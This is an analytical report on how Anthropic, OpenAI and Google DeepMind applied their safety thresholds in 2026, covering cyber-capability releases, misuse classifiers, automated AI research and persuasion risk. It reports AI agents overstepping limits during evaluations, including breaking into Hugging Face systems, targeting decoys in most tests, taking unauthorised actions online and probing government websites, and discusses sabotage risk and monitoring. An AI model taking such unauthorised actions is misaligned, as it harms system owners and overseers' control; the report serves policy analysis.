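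No rule required Anthropic to restrict the release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the decision did not come from the requirements of its scaling policy, and none of the four thresholds would have covered it. The closest thing to a basis is a passage in an appendix, where Anthropic says its listed commitments do not prevent it from taking other cautious steps, "such as refraining from training or deploying models". The company had revised the policy on 2 April to clarify that it may consider pausing outside the listed cases. The policy therefore allowed Anthropic to hold the model back, but would also have allowed it to release the model to everyone.

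The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since cited the restriction as proof that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Only about two months passed between the April announcement and the June release of a public model of the same class, so the four months must have started before the announcement, perhaps when Anthropic first had a working model. The claim may well be accurate, but an outsider can't confirm the starting date.

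### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with filters on cybersecurity and biology, and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users with some of those safeguards removed. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the first recipients of Mythos 5 as the Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers, with wider programmes for trusted users to follow.

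When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model, answers instead. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes this rerouting for questions about cybersecurity and biology, and Forrester adds chemistry. Users see a message that the weaker model is responding, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the release. Anthropic also keeps business customers' data for 30 days. It says this will help it manage malicious activity and that the data won't be used for training.

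If a filter wrongly flags a network administrator's request as criminal, passing the request to an older model instead of refusing it means the administrator still gets an answer, though a worse one. Anthropic can therefore set the filter to catch more borderline requests than users would otherwise tolerate. The safety of this arrangement depends on the older model being unable to do serious harm with the same request.

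Anthropic says the fallback operates in fewer than 5% of sessions and that its testers found no universal jailbreaks. The 5% figure mostly measures how often users are inconvenienced, not what share of dangerous requests the filters catch. It is also an average over all users, so people who work in security probably see the fallback far more often.

Axios noted that Anthropic had taken less than three months to go from judging no safeguard sufficient to releasing a public version. The two decisions are compatible, since the obstacle in April was a lack of adequate filters and by June the company believed it had built them. But Anthropic had not published how good the filters needed to be, so nobody outside the company could tell whether they had improved enough to meet a fixed standard or whether Anthropic had relaxed the standard.

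The US government soon disagreed with Anthropic's judgement. According to *AI #173*, a weekly commentary, Fable 5 was offline and the Trump administration was insisting that Anthropic block a way around the filters before the model could return. *AI #173* calls this demand impossible to meet without making Fable much worse at programming, because the skill needed to write secure code is too close to the skill needed to break into it.

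This objection is much stronger for cybersecurity than for biological weapons. Ordinary programmers have to find and fix security flaws as part of their work, while few biologists need help with the steps that Anthropic's biological classifiers are meant to block. A filter can still slow an attack and send the most blatant requests to a weaker model. But it can't withhold all of a model's skill at attack from the public without also withholding some of its skill at defence, which is the main argument for a second product for vetted users. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so the administration's objection didn't keep the product line off the market permanently.

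### The November delays

On 30 November Amodei disclosed several delays, which some of the coverage conflated. The six-week delay applies to training. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model) for its next frontier model from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Its stated purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei denied that any particular security incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

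Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models because of its misuse filters. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei wrote that the company's classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause would last until they improved. Johnson applies the six weeks to this pause as well, but Ortutay, Rojas and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, apply them only to the training pause. Amodei gives no length for the release pause in the quoted passage, so the six weeks don't indicate how long it will take to improve the filters.

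Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring. This limit guards against a model taking unauthorised actions inside the company's systems, which filters against malicious customers don't prevent. Nolan reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional staff from its model-building teams to work such as security, alignment and safeguards.

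To justify the release pause, Amodei cites one conclusion about the classifiers but gives no test result and names no model. He refers to misuse in general, which includes biological weapons, so it isn't clear how much of the decision concerned hacking. He writes that the pause had delayed "some model launches". Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay, but it isn't clear whether they were among the delayed launches or whether the pause began after their release.

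In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's measures as first steps towards voluntarily following principles that he would like Congress to adopt. He does not say that the scaling policy required the delays. According to Ortutay, one of the principles would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Amodei therefore wants the law to include a kind of trigger that Anthropic's policy lacks for cyberattacks.

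He could answer that there is no contradiction because a law would bind his competitors too, which is the argument behind the version 3.0 rewrite of the policy. That argument explains why Anthropic might refuse to promise a pause at a cyber threshold, but not why the policy has no such threshold. The policy's table already separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it could have included a row for cyberattacks with the same separation.

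### OpenAI's written levels

OpenAI has tracked cybersecurity as a category of severe risk since its first Preparedness Framework. A model is rated High if it removes existing obstacles to cyberattacks at scale. It can do this by automating either a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

The company's 2026 governance framework has three tiers. The upper two closely follow the High and Critical definitions:

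| Tier in the governance framework | What the model can do | Closest Preparedness level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help to active operations that use known methods | Below High |
| 2 | Gives small organisations substantial help by removing obstacles to attacks at scale | High |
| 3 | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal | Critical |

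Tier 1 is broader than its position suggests, because it includes a model that gives real technical help to someone carrying out an attack, as long as the methods are already known. Tiers 2 and 3 use terms that need interpretation, such as "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" and "many". Two competent assessors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a company's network was reasonably hardened.

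Reaching a tier doesn't automatically stop a release. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce it, but OpenAI itself decides what level is acceptable. Staff must document why they find the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. They also treat a test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may later bring out more.

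### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, soon alleged that the release violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without protections against the model itself, meaning measures to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group did not allege that OpenAI had left the model open to criminals. It read the Preparedness Framework as requiring protections against the model itself for any model with High cyber capability.

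OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained in the model's system card what it had meant. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra protections only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over an extended period without human direction. It concluded from proxy tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

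The disagreement is about whether the framework sets one condition or two. If High cyber capability is enough, OpenAI had to apply the corresponding safeguards once it rated the model High. If the model must also have long-range autonomy, the rating alone did not require further safeguards. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the second condition was unmet, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already led public measures of autonomous work. It also argued that a company that finds its own rule unclear should clarify it before releasing a model.

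OpenAI's reading is sensible for safety, because a model that can write an attack but loses track of the task after an hour is less likely to cause a disaster by itself than one that can work alone for days. It is much less satisfactory as compliance. OpenAI wrote the rule, found the ambiguity, resolved it in its own favour and published the explanation with the product. It also relied on proxy tests for an ability it had no definitive way to measure, whereas in other cases it has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

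California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the complaint did not publicly settle which reading was correct.

OpenAI later changed its approach somewhat. Its governance framework of May 2026, which it designates as its SB 53 framework, rates cyber offence and loss of control separately. It describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. Neither set of tiers has its own list of required safeguards, which would make a complaint like the one in February harder to bring. OpenAI instead promises to fit its measures to the model and its deployment.

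OpenAI has become clearer about the Critical level, though. In September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) said that a model with such abilities needs protection against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Both protections apply during development as well as before release. This is close to what The Midas Project had wanted at the High level.

An incident in the intervening months made the watchdog's concern look more reasonable. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later built a simulated version of the test with decoy targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model rated High, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the original incident. This evidence concerns a different model,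 so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the disputed protections, but it does show that unauthorised action by a High-rated model was a practical problem within months of the dispute.

### Astra and the pauses in training

In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. The company paused some internal work and began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training, so that staff could interrupt risky activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the slowdown.

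On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The model had scored 100% on a public benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In separate expert-led assessments, it produced working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system.

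These results match the written definition fairly well, since they involve unknown flaws, well-defended systems and work done largely without human help. Whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems is debatable, but OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation.

OpenAI announced at the same time that Astra's safeguards were now sufficient for release. In tests designed to get past its defences, the model refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also never targeted the decoys in the simulated evaluation. About one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, but other filters and monitoring operate behind them. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions first, then extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

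The pauses in training had a different origin. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, named both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as signs of growing risk. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI later said it stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the incident and held back certain larger runs for longer. On 28 August, it restarted the large run it had paused, under new security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

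In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in development in three months. The agents' behaviour prompted the pause, regardless of their capability rating. OpenAI's restraint in 2026 therefore came partly from its written cyber levels and partly from discretion.

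### What a written threshold adds

The Mythos Preview restriction is the best argument for giving developers discretion, because a company that consulted only its thresholds would have had no reason to hold the model back. Some risks also fall outside the written categories. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the announcement and withheld the methods. Anthropic's four thresholds don't cover this ability, and OpenAI's cyber tiers are an awkward fit because they mostly describe attacks on particular systems.

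Written thresholds can also become less informative over time. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February, and by August the rating no longer distinguished an exceptional model from the company's ordinary flagship. The rating still matters if specific safeguards come with it, which is why the February dispute was not only about how the model was classified.

Both companies ended up offering the public a model with safeguards and giving vetted defenders more of its cyber capability. OpenAI's decisions were easier to follow because it had defined its threshold publicly beforehand. It disclosed which level Astra might have reached, and later the evidence that convinced it that Astra had, so the public could compare both with the definition. Anthropic disclosed its decisions about Mythos Preview and Fable 5 and much of its reasoning, but the public had no earlier statement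 to compare them with.

The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint was possible only because OpenAI had written down an obligation. Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold, so nobody could accuse the company of breaching one by releasing Fable 5. This discourages developers from making specific promises, because such promises make them easier to embarrass. An unclear rule that the public can argue about is still better than no rule, provided that the developer corrects the wording afterwards.

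Anthropic could add a cyber threshold without giving up its discretion. The threshold would set a minimum, and the company's policy already allows precautions outside the listed cases. OpenAI's most useful fix would be to state whether High cyber capability alone requires protections against the model's own actions.

Anthropic has begun to give outsiders another way to check its decisions. Evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside the company and, Johnson reports, have "employee-like access". They may be able to see how the misuse classifiers perform and which launches Anthropic has delayed. If Anthropic also published the standard it expects those classifiers to meet, the evaluators could report whether the next model's classifiers met it.

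## Automated AI research and loss of control

Anthropic's scaling policy has had a threshold for automated AI research since October 2024, though it has none for cyber. The company has rewritten the threshold four times, and in November 2026 it told prospective investors that it had met the latest version. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the work. If the loop ran fast enough, a developer could have a much more capable model before learning how to test or control the last one.

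### From self-copying to research

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic set a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there without human help. A model that reached it would need stronger protections. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically require stronger protections. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it had set the threshold partly to have one in place while it worked out what the threats were. By 2024 it no longer thought that this ability, at the level first set, called for ASL-3 protections.

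The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split it in two. A model would cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it. Once a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an argument identifying the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

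On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". When the company had similar doubts about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons, it treated the model as if it had crossed the relevant threshold. It kept Opus 4.6 officially below the threshold but still published a written argument about sabotage, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rates the risk "very low but not negligible".

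Anthropic therefore produced much the same documentation for Opus 4.6 as it would have for a model that had crossed the threshold. But anyone who read only the determination would have learned that Anthropic's AI couldn't yet do a junior researcher's job, and could not have checked that judgement, which the company itself found too subjective.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both thresholds with one, and automating entry-level research was no longer enough to cross it.

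### Eighty-one-fold progress

Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation of AI research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

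Because AI gains multiply from year to year, doubling the pace of progress means squaring the annual gain. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company that makes that gain in one year has doubled its rate of progress. An 18-fold gain in one year would mean progress at only about 1.3 times the baseline rate.

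AI researchers can't quickly produce more chips, so most of the extra gain would probably have to come from efficiency. If computing power still grows threefold, efficiency has to improve 27-fold for a combined 81-fold gain, which means fitting three ordinary years of efficiency gains into one.

Doubling researchers' productivity is much easier than doubling the pace of progress. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one, and readers told Anthropic that this could refer to either progress or productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies progress. A researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run on the same chips, and improvements get harder to find once the easiest ones have been made. Suppose that quadrupling researchers' output only doubles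 the pace of efficiency gains. Efficiency then improves ninefold in a year instead of threefold, while computing power still triples. The combined gain is 27-fold, which would ordinarily take a year and a half.

In July, version 3.4 excluded a further case, in which AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose progress without AI tools would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year, and the tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, because threefold growth would take two years to reach ninefold, but progress is no faster than before the slowdown. Anthropic now requires a doubling against both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it saw before such help, sustained over at least three generations of models. It reasons that the slowdown and the help from AI could keep cancelling out, without causing runaway acceleration.

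This makes sense if the slowdown lasts. If its cause is temporary, such as a chip shortage, progress could jump when the shortage ends. The company would also have come to depend on AI for half its progress (since 3 × 3 = 9) without reaching its own warning level.

Anthropic calls the doubling a potential early warning, but its greatest worry is a far larger acceleration. Zvi quotes the company's August 2026 Risk Report, in which the most acute scenario is a gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year, or roughly three to ten years of progress at the baseline of ninefold a year.

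### Judging without tests

Tasks set for a model cannot measure the pace of a company's research, and Anthropic's research tasks had also become too easy. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had beaten the best human performance on all of them, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the model's system card. Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, but it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model.

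Part of the evidence came from a survey of 18 Anthropic staff. Anthropic put the gain in productivity at about fourfold, which it considered too little to double progress. The sample was small, and Anthropic had already had trouble with this kind of evidence. METR had concluded that the automated-research section of the February Risk Report, as first submitted, did not adequately support its conclusion. It found the staff survey behind that section weak and miscounted. METR then wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

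Anthropic also tracked the pace of progress directly, with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *RSP Evaluations*, from the same set of notes, reports that the index had been rising between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast as before, depending on where analysts placed the start of the acceleration. Most of that range is above a doubling. Anthropic gave four reasons for not attributing it to AI:

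- It could confidently trace the gains to advances by human researchers.
- The index reflected work done with earlier models, before Mythos Preview existed.
- A fourfold gain in productivity produces a much smaller gain in progress.
- Early claims of large contributions by AI had not held up when staff investigated them.

The first and last reasons are the strongest because staff can check them against specific discoveries. They are also the hardest for outsiders to check because the discoveries are trade secrets. Under the current wording, automation only has to be a plausible cause of much of the acceleration, so showing that people made some of the main advances wouldn't rule that out.

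Outside evaluators also lacked hard enough tests. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1, in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

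All this evidence now goes into written risk arguments. Anthropic tried the format in a 2025 pilot risk report, which METR and an internal stress-testing team reviewed, and later used it for its regular Risk Reports. A written argument can combine several kinds of weak evidence, and critics can dispute each step. But unlike a test with a preset score, it has no result that would force the company to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

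### The August ratings

In the August report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not met the research threshold. The Next Web reported that research was moving faster, but not yet twice as fast. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote it was "less confident in this assessment".

Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, made from problems its staff had already solved. A model has to find the root cause of each problem, and Anthropic left out those that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8%, and an internal model, Model 2, 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. These scores probably understate how much ordinary work the models can do, because the test excludes the easiest problems.

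Zvi also reports that many of Anthropic's engineers thought AI might be able to fully replace junior employees within several months. That would have come close to crossing the threshold as worded in March 2025, but under the 2026 wording it was evidence that the models still fell short, because they couldn't replace senior researchers.

The August report has a separate rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings. The rating covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

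Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes those incidents. On 30 July the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. A misconfiguration had left an outside contractor's test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards in both the evaluations and the institute's test.

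None of the incidents threatened a global catastrophe, and Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a risk rating of "very low". It chose "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. This was sensible, since the company had found its three cases only in a retrospective review. Zvi would have leaned towards "medium". He also points out that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so the overall rating could hardly have been lower. He doubts that the ratings have strict definitions, and without them the size of the change is hard to interpret.

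The wording of these ratings had already caused some confusion. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It rated alignment risk "low" in a June copy of the Mythos 5 system card and "very low" in a July copy. Anthropic wrote in both copies that the rating "remains" the same, so the June wording was probably a slip. Still, someone who had saved only the June copy would have seen no increase in August.

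Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, but the August ratings cover it anyway, because a model can interfere with research or speed it up without reaching a customer. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it widely inside the company, starting with a limited deployment in places with better controls. Zvi welcomes the review but notes that it was much shorter than one before a public release and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. For this group of harms, the decision to use a model internally may matter more than the decision to release it.

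METR staff reviewed both parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already.

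### Crossing the threshold

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The main estimate is right at Anthropic's threshold, and the range extends well above and below it.

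According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amendment to the company's prospectus, filed on 10 November, in which Anthropic bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company wrote that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic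 expects as well as one it has observed.

The declaration has fewer consequences than the word "threshold" suggests. The rule on external review applies to models that cross the threshold, so it is unclear whether the rule applies yet if the company has crossed it but none of its current models has. Anthropic's promise to delay also covers models it will "imminently develop", but depends on what competitors are doing.

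Anthropic's other plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, and internal red-teaming that finds more jailbreaks than its public bounty programme. GovAI describes this as a commitment to pursue these goals, which is weaker than a promise to achieve them before going further. Anthropic had already moved the deadline for the first phase of the security research from May to September, and had become sceptical that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one or two years.

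### Three harms under one name

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also defined levels for AI research. The levels below come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| Developer and level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, current threshold | AI could replace the whole research staff, or progress doubles and AI is plausibly a substantial cause |
| OpenAI, High | The model is like a very capable mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher, compared with 2024 |
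| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost |

OpenAI's High level is close to the productivity measure that Anthropic ruled out in April, so a model could reach High at OpenAI long before a similar one crossed Anthropic's threshold. An AI that amounted to a superhuman research scientist would reach OpenAI's Critical level at any pace of progress. A model could also reach Critical through speed alone, by accelerating progress fivefold, which is well beyond the doubling that Anthropic treats as a warning.

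In its governance framework, OpenAI places self-improvement under "loss of control" and calls its other loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Google DeepMind has merged misalignment and automated research into one category. The combined category contains three different problems, any of which can occur without the others. Combining them is still convenient, because a misaligned model that does most of a company's research could do great harm.

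A model with misaligned goals could sabotage safety research without speeding up AI research. Self-improvement could be dangerous even if every model obeyed its owner. For example, Anthropic's August report describes an authoritarian government using it to build a lasting lead over other countries. Unauthorised action is a separate risk, because a model may break into a system just to finish the task it was given. Anthropic's misalignment analysis deliberately excludes honest mistakes and careless code, and Zvi argues that it therefore misses much of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

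The three problems also need different evidence. Developers have to look for self-improvement in the pace of a whole company's research, for misaligned goals in a particular model, and for unauthorised actions in records of what models did. OpenAI's firm tiers cover only self-improvement, yet it paused training in September because its agents had probed government websites. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about another ability, long-range autonomy. A single loss-of-control rating could stay the same while one of these problems got much worse.

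### Learning or moving the line

Anthropic presents its revisions as the result of learning from experience, and good evidence supports this. It gives a reason for most of them in its changelog. The April revision settled a real ambiguity, and Anthropic gave a reasoned argument for the July exclusion. METR has also found the underlying abilities hard to measure. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, which a company intent only on avoiding it would not have done.

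The dates support a less charitable interpretation. Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after writing that it was becoming hard to rule out. It excluded the productivity reading in the same month that it announced a model with an estimated fourfold gain in productivity. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, one week before the cut-off date for the August report, which concluded that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. Each change made the threshold harder to reach or excluded a reading that was easier to meet. By the time Anthropic declared a crossing, it had also withdrawn its unconditional promises to stop.

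Zvi expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model seems dangerous but is technically below the threshold. This fits Anthropic's record fairly well. It also means that the staff's opinion of a model is a more reliable guide to what the company will do than the written threshold is.

The February change is the hardest to defend as simply learning from experience. Anthropic could have kept the entry-level threshold as an early warning and added the higher one above it, and it says in its current policy that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible. The April and July changes are easier to justify. Suspicious timing is weak evidence against any of these changes, because flaws in a definition often become obvious only when a model comes close to meeting it.

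Dated drafts of each revision, alongside the test results that staff had at the time, would be better evidence. They would support Anthropic's account if someone proposed the July exclusion before anyone had estimated how much AI was speeding up research, and the critics' account if the proposal followed a warning from evaluators. Some of these records probably exist, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose changes and the board must approve them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

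Anthropic could also assess each new model against the previous wording for a year after every revision, and publish the results under both wordings. This would show whether the revision had changed the result, without revealing research secrets. The next test may come soon, because version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, three weeks after it declared the threshold met.

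## Persuasion and manipulation at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic reworded its research threshold several times but never dropped the category. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk from December 2023 but removed it in April 2025. It listed the risk again in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", without any level that could delay a release. Google DeepMind added a critical level for manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion.

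*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats persuasion as any influence meant to change what people believe or do. Manipulation is the harmful kind that bypasses their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A chatbot that cites good evidence for a vaccine is persuading without manipulating. It would be manipulating if it invented a deadline to hurry someone into an investment.

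### Four levels and a limit on release

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. It described the four categories as an attempt at the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The worry about persuasion was its cost. Changing people's minds usually takes a lot of human work, such as a long personal conversation or a polished podcast, and a model could do it for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore defined most of the levels by the human persuasion that a model could match:

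| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | Like typical human content, such as a reputable newspaper's op-ed or a conversation with a random person | Release it |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Neither release it nor develop it further |

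OpenAI applied these limits to a model's rating after adding safeguards. It thought a High model could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes", and that a Critical one would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. But it called its levels speculative and didn't define "country-wide change agent". It also had no level between an ordinary newspaper column and a person who could change a country.

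The category also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). OpenAI published findings under the framework for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. By April 2025 its recent models had reached Medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. Medium was the highest rating that allowed a release, so if a later model had reached High, OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before launch or change the rule.

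### Five criteria

OpenAI changed its criteria for tracking capabilities in April 2025, while its models were still rated Medium for persuasion. The new framework tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable", criteria that OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but didn't say which criteria they fail.

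OpenAI considers a risk *plausible* if it can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. It sketched such a path for persuasion in 2023, when it wrote about elections and control of nation-states. Persuasion therefore meets this criterion, unless OpenAI has since decided that those scenarios were wrong.

A risk counts as *measurable* only if a test closely tracks its potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure how far one conversation moves someone's opinion, but many steps lie between a changed opinion and a national disaster. OpenAI could reasonably argue that no existing test covers those steps.

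Persuasion could fail the *severe* criterion simply because OpenAI measures severe harm in thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. A stolen election wouldn't count unless it also led to deaths or losses on that scale. OpenAI mentions its "specific definition of severe harms" immediately before it excludes persuasion, which suggests that this was the reason.

OpenAI counts a risk as *net new* only if the tools of 2021 could not have produced the outcome at the same scale, at the same cost or for the same kind of attacker. Propaganda existed long before then, but holding a separate, tailored conversation with each of a million voters used to require a huge number of canvassers. Persuasion therefore meets the definition if OpenAI applies the criteria of scale and cost as written.

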